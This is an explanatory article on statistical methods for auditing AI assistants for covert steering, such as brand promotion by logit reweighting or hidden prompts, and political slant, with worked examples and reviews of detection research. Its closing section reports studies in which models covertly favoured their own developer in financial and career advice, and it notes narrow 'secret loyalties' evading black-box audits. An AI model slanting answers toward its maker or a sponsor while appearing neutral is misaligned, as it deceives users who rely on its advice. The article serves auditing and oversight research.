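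Richter and colleagues tested the method with no tolerance on three open models. They removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions of each along the way. The Perspective API classifier scored the toxicity of the versions' answers. The researchers ran the test 48 times per version, using up to 2,000 prompts each time. It detected the change almost 80% of the time even for the Llama 3 8B versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more.

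They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translating and describing code. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0038, the estimated distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. The test detected all five versions in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. In a separate experiment on translation quality, it nearly always distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, after only 100 prompts. The difference in quality was large, with an average score of 0.17 for Llama 3 and 0.30 for Aya.

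The guarantee against false alarms is proved mathematically, and the experiments add little evidence for it. Richter and colleagues compared their test with an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts. On each of two of the three unchanged models, the ordinary test raised false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%), compared with at most one of 24 (4.2%) for theirs, a difference of only one or two runs per model.

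Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult in practice. When the researchers estimated the distance for two of the more heavily altered versions, the estimate kept rising as they added data, so the tolerated change depends partly on how much data the auditor used to set it. They also warn that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, which might include steering on a single subject.

### Mirrored questions about brands

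A behaviour score can also compare how the assistant treats two sides. Camargo suggests asking it many times to "Compare Brand A with Brand B" and just as often to "Compare Brand B with Brand A". Both orders are needed because language models often favour an option for its place in the prompt. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) analysed 14,395 product-ranking trials and attributed 82.4% of the variation to product details such as price and rating, 6.5% to position in the list and 1.2% to the brand. These shares depend on how much the experiment varied each factor, but position can easily outweigh a brand preference. The brand mattered most for products of medium quality, so an auditor should ask about closely matched products.

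Suppose an auditor asks the question in both orders and gets the results below. The last two columns use the logit of each share, $\log(p/(1-p))$. The average of the two logits measures the preference for A, and half their difference measures the advantage of being named first.

| | A recommended when named first | A recommended when named second | Preference for A | Advantage of being named first |
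|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 70% | 40% | +0.22 | 0.63 |
| Reference copy | 59% | 29% | −0.28 | 0.63 |

An auditor who used only the first order would conclude that the service strongly favours brand A. Using both orders shows that most of this apparent preference comes from the order, and that the remaining preference corresponds to a share of only about 55%. The reference copy slightly prefers brand B, so the service has moved the preference by 0.5 towards A. With 200 answers in each order from each source, that shift is 3.3 standard errors. A nearly balanced result without a reference copy therefore doesn't rule out steering.

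An unbalanced result doesn't prove steering either, because models can evidently learn to prefer well-known brands from their training data. In *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), Monaco, Lenti and Pierri collected 19,200 answers to shopping questions from three AI search engines. The most popular fifth of brands appeared between 1.4 and 2.8 times as often as the average brand, and the engines favoured popular brands even with web search off. In a second experiment, they gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. The page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one.

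*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) warns against taking an audit's list of brands from the assistant's own answers. A brand that the service has suppressed might never appear in them. For longer lists of products, *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) shuffles the order many times and measures how well the resulting rankings agree. Random sampling would cause some disagreement even with a fixed order, so the auditor should also repeat one order as a baseline.

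### Mirrored questions about politics

Political audits use the same idea. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for the Democratic position on healthcare and another to argue for the Republican one. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the model gave both sides equally detailed and well-supported help, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

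| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The percentages don't show which side got better answers in the remaining pairs. They also don't measure the models alone, because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic found that such prompts can noticeably affect the results. Llama 4's low score could come from its training, so it isn't evidence of hidden steering.

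OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a similar evaluation based on realistic user questions. The evaluation leaves out answers that rely on web search, so it would miss a slant in the choice of sources.

An unbalanced set of questions can itself produce a slant in the results. The Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, has 36 right-wing statements and only 20 left-wing ones, so a model that tends to agree with everything would look right-wing, as *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) points out. Models still score clearly left on the test. The paper attributes part of this to sycophancy, meaning that a model adapts its answers to the views it expects the questioner to have. Mirrored statements cancel a general tendency to agree, but not sycophancy towards a presumed auditor. Comparing the service with a reference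 copy on the same questions should cancel both, provided the two have the same tendencies before steering.

### Errors in scoring the answers

Except for the embedding comparison, these tests need a program to decide what each answer recommends or how favourable it is. Brand names are relatively easy to identify. Monaco and colleagues had a language model list the brands in each answer, and 96% of the names it extracted from a sample of 30 answers were correct. That figure doesn't account for brands the model missed.

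Judging a stance is harder. When Anthropic compared graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar task. The models' high agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they could make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one merely said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked the same pair as uneven.

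The effect of these errors depends on the test's design. If one grader scores answers from both the service and the reference copy without knowing which is which, its errors don't cause extra false alarms. Under the null hypothesis the answers have the same distribution, so their scores do too, however poor the grader is. The errors only reduce the test's power. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, their test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. Without a reference copy, however, a grader that rates left-wing arguments as more convincing can make a balanced assistant look slanted.

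A grader's scores can also reflect something other than the slant. If it scores longer answers as more favourable, an update that lengthens the answers will look like steering. Richter and colleagues accept imperfect scores as a way to find changes, but warn that a positive result may come from an unrelated behaviour. The auditor should have people read some of the answers that triggered an alarm. Using a grader other than the audited company's own model is also safer, since the company could reweight its own model's verdicts as well.

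Comparisons over time can also mislead because the grader may change between the two dates. Suppose 30% of answers favour brand A on both dates, and the grader correctly marks 90% of them as favourable. If an update raises the share of neutral answers that it wrongly marks as favourable from 10% to 15%, the measured share rises from 34% to 37.5%, which is a larger increase than a bias of 0.1 would cause. An auditor who has kept the old answers can avoid this problem by mixing them with the new ones and grading them all again.

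For continuous monitoring, Li adds a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current grader rescores them at regular intervals, and a second betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. The service can't affect these answers, so a change in the gap must come from the grader. If this second test raises an alarm before the main test or soon after it, the method attributes the change to the grader. It did so in all 60 runs in which Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader. With a stricter grading instruction, it was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another. If the grader and the service change at about the same time, the method still attributes the change only to the grader, so the auditor would have to repeat the comparison with a stable grader to find the steering.

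## Can steering on one unnamed topic be found?

A company can bias an assistant on one subject, such as headphones, and leave it fair on all others. An auditor who asks only about laptops and phones will then see normal answers, however many they collect. The auditor usually doesn't know which subject to check, so they can either mix questions on many subjects and look for an overall shift, or test each subject separately and account for the ones that look suspicious by chance.

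### How pooling dilutes the shift

Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of questions that trigger the steering. If the steering raises brand A's rate from $p$ to $p'$ on those questions and leaves the rest alone, the overall rate is

$$(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon p' = p + \varepsilon(p' - p)$$

Because the shift shrinks to $\varepsilon$ times its size while the random variation hardly changes, the auditor needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as many answers.

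Suppose users ask about 100 equally common topics, and the company steers one of them with $\delta = 0.5$. On every topic, the unsteered assistant names brand A in 30% of its answers, and the auditor knows this. Steering raises the rate to 41.4% on the steered topic but only to 30.11% overall. An auditor who knows the topic needs about 105 answers to detect the steering, whereas one who pools all the answers needs about a million.

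Testing each topic separately takes far fewer answers, but it requires a stricter threshold. If an auditor runs a 5% test on each of 100 unsteered topics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests, so each topic is tested at 0.05%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. This raises the threshold from 1.645 to 3.29 standard errors. Each topic then needs 284 answers instead of 105, for a total of about 28,000.

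The table extends the example to other numbers of topics, always with one steered topic and 80% power.

| Number of topics | Answers needed if the topic is known | Total if the auditor tests every topic | Total if the auditor pools all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 2,000 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 105 | 28,400 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 105 | 371,000 | 100 million |

These figures assume that each topic offers a comparable choice that the auditor can measure. If the unsteered assistant names brand A only 1% of the time on the steered topic, that topic alone needs roughly 4,600 answers. The auditor must also know what to count. If they don't know which of three brands the company favours, and each brand starts near 30%, they have to run 300 tests. That raises the total only to about 33,000 answers, because the same answers can be used to test all three brands.

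Choosing topics that are too broad increases the number of answers needed more than choosing topics that are too narrow. Suppose the auditor tests "electronics" as one topic, but it consists of ten equally common subjects and the company steers only headphones. The shift within electronics is then a tenth of the shift within headphones, and the audit needs about 2.8 million answers. If the auditor had split the 100 broad topics into 1,000 narrow ones, the audit would have needed 371,000 answers.

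Auditors can collect fewer answers by testing in two rounds. In the first, they collect 150 answers on each of the 100 topics and keep the topics that fail an ordinary 5% test. About five honest topics will fail by chance, and the steered one will fail about 90% of the time. In the second round, they collect 230 new answers on each remaining topic and apply a Bonferroni correction for that smaller number of tests. This finds the steered topic about 80% of the time with about 16,400 answers in total. The second round has to use new answers because the auditors chose these topics for their high counts in the first round.

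### Accepting a few false leads

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of falsely accusing the company on even one topic. An auditor who only wants a list of topics to investigate can tolerate a few false positives, and can instead use false-discovery control, which limits their expected share among the reported topics.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $\alpha k / N$, and reports the first $k$ topics. Suppose the five smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0014, 0.0018 and 0.011. Their limits at $\alpha = 0.05$ are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025. If every later p-value is also above its limit, the auditor reports four topics. With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would report only the topic with a p-value below 0.0005.

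The advantage depends on how many topics the company steers. If it steers only one, the smallest p-value is held to the same limit as under Bonferroni, so the auditor gains almost nothing. If it steers ten of the 100 topics, the auditor needs about 20,000 answers to find each with 80% power, compared with 28,400 under Bonferroni.

### Higher criticism

Sometimes no single topic looks suspicious enough to report, but more topics look slightly suspicious than chance would explain. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops a test for this situation from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. In the story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

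Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to a whole range of levels. With the p-values in increasing order, $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(N)}$, the higher criticism statistic is

$$\text{HC} = \max_i \frac{\sqrt{N}\left(i/N - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

where $i$ usually runs over the smaller half of the p-values. Each term compares the share of results at or below some level with the share that chance would produce, measured in standard deviations.

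Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 topics and finds 22 p-values of 0.01 or less, when chance would produce about 10. The higher criticism statistic is then at least $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.012 / \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} = 3.8$. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) recommend ignoring p-values below $1/N$, because the smallest ones make the statistic erratic. In their simulations, the 5% threshold for 1,000 tests is 3.17 with this change. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis that none of the 1,000 topics is steered, even if no single p-value is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.00005.

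Ingster, another statistician, had earlier established when detection is possible. Suppose the company steers $N^{1-\beta}$ of the $N$ topics, with $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer steered topics. On each steered topic, the test statistic has a mean of $\sqrt{2r \ln N}$ standard errors instead of zero. As $N$ grows, a reliable test exists if $r$ is above a limit called the detection boundary, and no test works if $r$ is below it. The boundary is $r = \beta - 1/2$ when $\beta$ is at most 3/4, and $r = (1 - \sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ when $\beta$ is larger.

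The fewer topics the company steers, the larger the shift on each must be for anyone to detect it. The best possible test is the Neyman-Pearson likelihood ratio test, which requires knowing how many topics the company steers and how strongly. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary without that knowledge.

With 10,000 topics, the boundary is an average shift of about 1.5 standard errors if the company steers 32 topics, 2.1 if it steers ten and 2.8 if it steers three. In the brand example with $\delta = 0.5$, reaching these shifts takes about 37, 74 and 124 answers per topic. A real audit would need more answers, because the theory describes the limit as the number of topics grows.

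A Bonferroni test has the same boundary as higher criticism when $\beta$ is at least 3/4, which here means ten steered topics or fewer, so higher criticism doesn't help with a single steered topic. With 32 steered topics, Bonferroni's boundary requires about 20% more answers than higher criticism's, and the gap grows as the number of steered topics approaches 100. In one of Donoho and Jin's simulations, 1,000 of a million tests had an average shift of two standard deviations. The higher criticism values were well separated from those in simulations with no shifted tests, whereas a Bonferroni test would catch at least one of the 1,000 only about a third of the time.

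The theory starts from normally distributed test statistics, which are a poor model for brands that an assistant rarely names. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) proves that higher criticism also reaches the detection boundary for a much wider class of distributions.

The method can also look for promoted words instead of topics. *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Testing Authorship* (2019) applies it to a similar problem, in which a few words out of thousands differ in frequency between two authors and none is decisive. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) analyses the general case and calculates each word's p-value with an exact binomial test. Suppose an auditor collects equally many answers from the service and the reference copy, and 40 of them contain "reliable". If the sources are the same,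 each of those 40 is equally likely to come from either. If 28 come from the service and 12 from the copy, the one-sided p-value is about 0.008. That wouldn't be significant after correcting for thousands of words, but it can contribute to the higher criticism statistic.

The p-values of words that tend to appear in the same answers aren't independent, so the auditor should set the threshold by shuffling whole answers between the two sources. The calibration method can change the p-value greatly. For one gene dataset in their review, Donoho and Jin got about 0.00005 from simulated normal scores and about 0.01 from shuffling the data.

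### Lessons from edited watermarks

Research on edited watermarks deals with a similar mixture. When someone rewrites part of a watermarked text, some tokens remain connected to the key and the rest become noise, and the verifier doesn't know which are which. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) measured how edits affected detection in 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a standard rule that adds up the evidence from all tokens detected 87.8% of the unedited texts. It detected 64.7% after they replaced a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms, and 30.2% when they replaced the 5% that carried the most evidence.

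Li and colleagues propose a goodness-of-fit test instead. Like higher criticism, it compares the whole set of p-values with the even spread that chance would produce and finds the level where they differ most. It ignores the most extreme values, which are unstable. To find the test's limits, they let the share of surviving tokens shrink like $n^{-a}$ as the text length $n$ grows, and the model's uncertainty about each token shrink like $n^{-b}$. The test works when $2a + b < 1$, and every test fails when $2a + b > 1$. Rules that add up the evidence work only when $a + b < 1/2$. If $b = 0.4$, for example, the goodness-of-fit test needs more than about $n^{0.7}$ surviving tokens, and a sum needs more than about $n^{0.9}$. In a text of 10,000 tokens, these thresholds are about 630 and 4,000 tokens, although the theory leaves out constant factors.

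*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* supports this with experiments in which goodness-of-fit tests had the clearest advantage when an editor removed the most informative tokens. Under ordinary edits, they did about as well as the best sum-based test, or better. No single test was best in every case.

Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, distinguish three goals. Detection means establishing that the text contains some watermarked tokens, discovery means identifying at least a few of them with hardly any false positives, and classification means labelling every token correctly as watermarked or not. They prove that discovery is strictly harder than detection for rules that judge each token separately. Such rules can't achieve classification anywhere in the range they studied,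 because catching the weakly marked tokens also brings in too many unmarked ones.

The discovery method, SPOT, tries many thresholds. At each one, it estimates how many unmarked tokens would pass by chance and divides that by the number of all tokens that passed. It then picks the least strict threshold at which this estimated share of false discoveries is low enough.

The same calculation shows how an auditor can detect steering without being able to name the topic. In the example with 1,000 topics, 22 had p-values of 0.01 or less and chance would produce about 10, so nearly half of the 22 are probably not steered. If only three topics have p-values below 0.001, where chance would produce one, then one of the three is probably not steered either. The auditor has good evidence that the company steers something, but no list of steered topics that they could publish.

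The mixture model carries over well to topic-restricted steering because each topic is either steered or not. The independence assumption also carries over if the auditor asks every question in a new session. Unlike a watermark verifier, who has only one text, an auditor can collect more answers on a suspicious topic.

A steering auditor has no key and must calculate the p-values from a reference copy, so it can't rely on the known null distribution. Higher criticism is very sensitive to small errors that all topics share. Suppose the reference copy understates brand A's rate by half a percentage point in every topic, and the auditor collects 284 answers on each of 1,000 topics. An honest service's scores will then average 0.2 standard errors, which is far too small to notice in one topic. But about 579 p-values, instead of the expected 500, will fall below 0.5, which gives a higher criticism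 value of about 5 and a false alarm.

Auditors can reduce this problem by subtracting the average score from each topic's score and dividing by the standard deviation, as Donoho and Jin did with their gene data. This also hides any steering that affects all topics equally, so auditors would need a separate test to detect it.

### Generating a list of suspicions

All these methods start from a list of topics or words. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate the writing of the list. Their pipeline looks for features of a request that change a model's decision although the model doesn't mention them in its reasoning. They applied it to seven models and three tasks, which were screening job applicants, approving loans and admitting students. It works as follows:

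1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups with similar content and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as an applicant's religion or the formality of the writing.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the concept and one that removes it.
3. The audited model decides on both versions. If it cites the concept as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decisions differ, the pipeline drops the concept.
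4. McNemar's test compares the two directions of change. If $b$ applications succeed only with the concept and $c$ succeed only without it, the test statistic is $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$. With 60 changes in one direction and 30 in the other, it is 3.2.

The pipeline applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts it tests. The o3 model proposes concepts without access to the audited model's decisions, so those decisions can't influence which concepts it proposes.

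To save money, the pipeline starts with a small sample and enlarges it in four to six stages. It uses the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which lets it report a bias early only on very strong evidence. A single test at the 5% level needs a p-value below about 0.00009 after a quarter of the data and below 0.0056 after half. The pipeline also stops testing a concept once the chance of a significant result falls below 1%. Together these rules save about a third of the cost of testing every concept on every application.

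Most of the biases the pipeline found were small. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion ($p \approx 9 \times 10^{-7}$ over 2,500 applications). The pipeline also found preferences that earlier researchers had identified by hand, including one for female job applicants in five of the seven models. The reported effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, similar to the 2.1 points that a logit bias of 0.1 adds to a 30% rate. Arcuschin and colleagues report that only 67% of the biases had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. This is surprising for results that had passed a stricter test, unless the intervals ignore the pairing of the applications.

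These were natural biases, which the models presumably learned in training. To test the pipeline on known biases, Arcuschin and colleagues added some to the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 that the model was instructed to hide (85%), and identified the direction of all 34 correctly. It missed the other six because the program that checks the model's reasoning misclassified them as mentioned. An auditor looking for steering could omit this check, since a steered assistant may openly praise brand A.

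The pipeline compares a service with itself, so it doesn't need a reference copy, but it also can't distinguish a preference learned in training from one the company added while serving the model. An auditor could send the same pairs to a reference copy and look for concepts whose effect differs between the copy and the service.

The pipeline's main weakness is that it can't find a bias that o3 doesn't propose. In five runs on the same model and task, the pipeline found the gender bias every time and a preference for proficient English four times. Those are fairly obvious candidates, and a company that steers answers about one obscure regulation would be harder to catch this way.

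### Amplifying a hidden preference

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026, Conference on Language Modeling) describes a method of searching for a preference without proposing candidates. It assumes that training a preference into a model also slightly changes the model's probabilities on unrelated prompts. The method tries to collect these traces and make them strong enough to appear in the text.

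The auditor freezes the original model's weights and adds a cartridge, a small set of trainable internal values that the model processes as if they came from a short text before the prompt. The auditor then trains the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary instructions to make the original model's next-token probabilities match the suspect model's as closely as possible. The best cartridge was equivalent to only 16 tokens, too small to reproduce every difference between the two models. It therefore tends to learn whatever shifts the probabilities in the same direction across many prompts, such as a preference for one brand, and to miss the scattered changes that training also causes.

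In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to prefer either owls or the soft drink Fanta. The training text consisted only of number sequences, but the model picked up the preference because it learned to copy the probabilities of a teacher model whose system prompt stated that preference. The trained models showed their preference when asked about animals or drinks but not on other subjects. An automated auditor called Petri then questioned each model in 30 separate sessions and tried to name the preference.

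| Model that Petri questioned | Sessions that named owls | Sessions that named Fanta |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 33% |
| Original model with a 16-token cartridge | 70% | 100% |
| Original model with a LoRA adapter | 10% | 47% |
| Fully retrained copy of the original model | 17% | 47% |

The larger adapters learned the preference too, but according to Talaei and colleagues they also learned to suppress it on other subjects. The improvement was smaller with another model, Qwen3-4B, where the cartridge raised detection from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

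The method also worked after further training. The researchers took a model that preferred owls and trained it on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on a test from 68.5% to 78.5%. With the cartridge, 28 of 30 audits still recovered the preference, compared with all 30 before the mathematics training. With LoRA or full retraining, only about 27% of audits did.

False findings are a serious problem for this kind of audit. In roughly 25% of the ordinary sessions, Petri reported a "pro-nuclear-energy" bias that nobody had put into the models, and in about 60% of those sessions it was the only bias reported. An auditor who ran 30 such sessions and accepted anything that came up once would almost certainly accuse an unsteered model of bias. Talaei and colleagues therefore count how many sessions report the same bias. Without the cartridge, though, an auditor who didn't know the answer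 could hardly tell from this count which preference was real, because Petri named Fanta in ten of 30 sessions and, at a rate of 25%, would name nuclear energy in seven or eight.

Petri also had considerable help in the experiments. It was told that someone had planted a preference, and one of the five versions of its instructions included a suggestion to ask about drinks, animals and brands. An auditor would need to know the false-alarm rate before accusing anyone, but Talaei and colleagues don't report one for cartridges trained on models without a hidden preference.

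Distill to Detect requires the original model's weights and the suspect model's probabilities. Its experiments used the 50 most probable tokens at each step, but commercial services usually return 20 or fewer. The method is also unlikely to find token reweighting restricted to one topic. Training leaves traces on unrelated prompts because it changes weights that the model uses for every subject, whereas serving software can switch on reweighting for one topic and leave the probabilities for all other subjects exactly as they were. The cartridge therefore has nothing to learn if none of the 5,000 instructions concerns the steered topic. If some do, the auditor can see the bias by comparing the probabilities directly and doesn't need a cartridge.

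Auditors who see only text have even less information. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits rarely revealed narrow loyalties trained into open models, even when the auditors knew whom the models favoured.

An auditor could draw questions at random from real conversations, which avoids relying on anyone's guesses about the topic. If the steered topic accounts for one question in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A single answer gives almost no evidence of a mild bias, so the auditor would still have to recognise the topic as worth asking about again.

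## Can a test show that a shift was deliberate?

An auditor who finds that the answers on a topic have shifted still doesn't know why. Suppose the assistant mentioned brand A in 30% of its answers about headphones in March and in 41% in April, with a p-value below 0.001. This supports the claim that the distribution changed. To accuse the company of steering by reweighting, the auditor would also have to show that the change came from reweighting and that someone intended its effect.

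Reweighting can raise a brand's share without anyone intending to promote it. For example, an engineer might lower the logit of brand B's name because the model kept inserting it into unrelated answers, which would raise brand A's share as a side effect. A company can also promote brand A deliberately without reweighting, by using a hidden prompt.

### Why text alone can't identify reweighting

Camargo proves that a reweighted model and a different model can produce exactly the same answers. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that the original model gives token $w$ after some text, and let $Q$ be any other distribution that gives positive probability only to tokens that $P$ also allows. The company adds this bias to each token's logit:

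$$b(w) = \log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

Adding $b(w)$ to a logit multiplies the token's probability by $e^{b(w)}$, which gives

$$P(w)\,e^{b(w)} = P(w)\,\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w)$$

These values already add up to one, so rescaling doesn't change them. If $Q(w)$ is zero, the software excludes the token. A second company could train a model that gives the probabilities $Q$ directly and serve it without any bias. Both services then draw from the same distribution, so a test that uses only their answers will report steering equally often for both.

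An example with three tokens shows the calculation:

| Token | Original model | Bias | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 30% | +0.51 | 50% |
| Brand B | 50% | −0.51 | 30% |
| Brand C | 20% | 0 | 20% |

A model fine-tuned on reviews that praise brand A could also give 50%, 30% and 20%, with no bias at all.

The proof covers one choice of token, but it extends to whole answers because the company can repeat the calculation at every step. This requires a bias that changes with the preceding text. A fixed bias vector is much less flexible, because it adds the same number to brand A's logit at every step. If brand A's log-odds against its competitors rise by 0.5 on every question, a fixed bias is a simpler explanation than retraining, which would normally shift the log-odds by different amounts on different questions.

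Camargo acknowledges that more information can greatly reduce the problem. If the company serves a model with published weights, the auditor can run them and see whether they produce the same shift. Log-probabilities alone help less, since they only describe $Q$ more precisely. Combined with known weights, they allow the subspace check, which works because a real model can't produce every possible distribution. A record of changes can also narrow down the cause, for example if it shows that the sampling software changed on the day of the shift but the weights and system prompt didn't. The record has to be complete, though, because a service can change its behaviour while keeping the same model name.

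### The traces of different causes

The table lists what an auditor should expect from seven causes. The entries follow from how each cause works and aren't measurements.

| Cause | Expected change | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Small errors on many subjects, with no consistent favourite | Run the same weights in both number formats |
| Model update | Changes in style, accuracy and preferences on many subjects | Compare answers to unrelated questions |
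| Changed temperature | Likely choices gain and unlikely ones lose, or the reverse | Use questions where brand A starts high and others where it starts low |
| Safety filter | Refusals or missing statements on certain subjects | Look for outputs that no longer occur |
| Provenance watermark | Shifts that depend on the preceding tokens and mostly cancel | Change the words just before the brand name |
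| Hidden prompt | A consistent change in content, possibly on one topic | Add a counter-instruction to the question |
| Topic-restricted promotion | Higher odds for the promoted words on one topic only | Compare the shift in log-odds across questions on that topic |

An auditor can fairly easily distinguish a temperature change from promotion. With two brands to choose from, the auditor can plot brand A's new log-odds on each question against the old ones. A lower temperature makes the line steeper, while a bias toward brand A moves the whole line up.

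A hidden prompt is much harder to distinguish from topic-restricted promotion because both can affect a single subject. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a counter-instruction in the user's message largely undid the prompted recommendations. A shift that persists despite a counter-instruction is therefore some evidence against a prompt, but fine-tuning could also produce such a shift. The distinction may not matter much to users, since a prompt that secretly favours a sponsor is just as deliberate as a logit bias.

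### Which signs favour steering

A shift that benefits one party is suspicious only if the auditor named that party in advance. An ordinary update will raise some brands and lower others. If an auditor tests 20 brands and then finds that one of the brands that rose advertises with the company, the match could easily be a coincidence.

A shift concentrated on one topic is stronger evidence, because most engineering changes affect many subjects. But such a shift can also have an innocent explanation. If brand A releases well-reviewed headphones and the assistant can search the web, the assistant will recommend brand A more often, but only for headphones, however the user words the question. To rule this out, the auditor would have to turn off web search or give the service and the reference copy the same documents.

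Camargo suggests repeating the measurement across paraphrases, languages, locations and account types. A shift that persists across paraphrases is unlikely to come from a watermark or from rounding errors when two tokens are nearly tied. But preferences learned in training also persist, so persistence is only weak evidence of steering rather than a model update.

The most informative test is to compare the service with the same weights running on another company's servers or the auditor's own. If brand A stays at 30% there, with the same visible prompt and settings, the published weights don't explain the 41%. The cause must be something else about the service, such as a hidden prompt, a filter, reweighting, or a different model behind the advertised name. The auditor can't make this comparison if the model's weights are secret.

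### Why a tiny p-value says little about intent

Bayes' rule shows how much these signs matter. Suppose that, in a given month, there is a 60% chance that nothing about the service changes, a 39% chance of an innocent change and a 1% chance that the company starts promoting brand A. The auditor runs a two-sided test with a threshold of 0.001. An innocent change shifts brand A's rate enough to trigger the test 30% of the time, and promotion does so 90% of the time. Multiplying the first two columns and rescaling the results gives the probabilities after a positive test:

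| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of a positive test | Probability after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Innocent change | 39% | 30% | 92.4% |
| Promotion of brand A | 1% | 90% | 7.1% |

The auditor can be almost certain that something changed, but the probability of promotion is still only about 7%. A stricter threshold of one in a million would leave it at 7.1% if both kinds of change still triggered the test equally often, because almost all of the doubt comes from innocent changes.

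These inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how common innocent changes are. If the company had promised to freeze the model version and the chance of an innocent change were only 1%, the same positive test would raise the probability of promotion to 69%.

Other signs can also raise the probability that a shift was deliberate. In the original example, the odds that the change was deliberate are 1 to 13. If brand A's rate went up, and half of all innocent changes would have lowered it, the odds rise to 2 to 13. If the shift is also confined to headphones, which happens in 80% of promotions but only 5% of innocent changes, the odds rise to 32 to 13, a probability of about 71%.

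The auditor then finds that the same weights don't show the shift on other servers. If this were true of every promotion but only 20% of the remaining innocent changes, the probability would rise from 71% to 92%. However, the innocent changes that affect only headphones may mostly be new filters or edited prompts, and neither would appear on other servers. In that case the comparison adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 71%. Treating the signs as independent would then overstate the case against the company.

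Even a strong case of this kind is only indirect evidence of intent. A contract with brand A or an internal instruction would be much stronger evidence. Camargo notes that the US Federal Trade Commission's guidance on endorsements emphasises disclosure when a commercial relationship could affect how consumers interpret a recommendation. Showing such a relationship requires evidence like payment records rather than answer counts.

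### A slant that comes from the model

Some models favour the company that made them, although there may be no policy telling them to. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (*Value Leakage*, 2026) studied cases where a model's own values influence its answers against the user's wishes. They call this leakage covert if someone who takes the model's statements at face value would think the answer is unbiased. They measured leakage by asking the same question many times and varying one detail that should not affect the answer.

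In one task, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

In another task, the user has a job offer that pays better but is less interesting than their current job, and asks only for relevant research papers. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper about how employees can reshape their work, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Fable 5 also described the paper as more supportive of leaving the current job when the offer came from Anthropic. Most models mentioned a possible bias in less than 1% of cases, but Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in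 about 55% of its answers when Anthropic made the offer.

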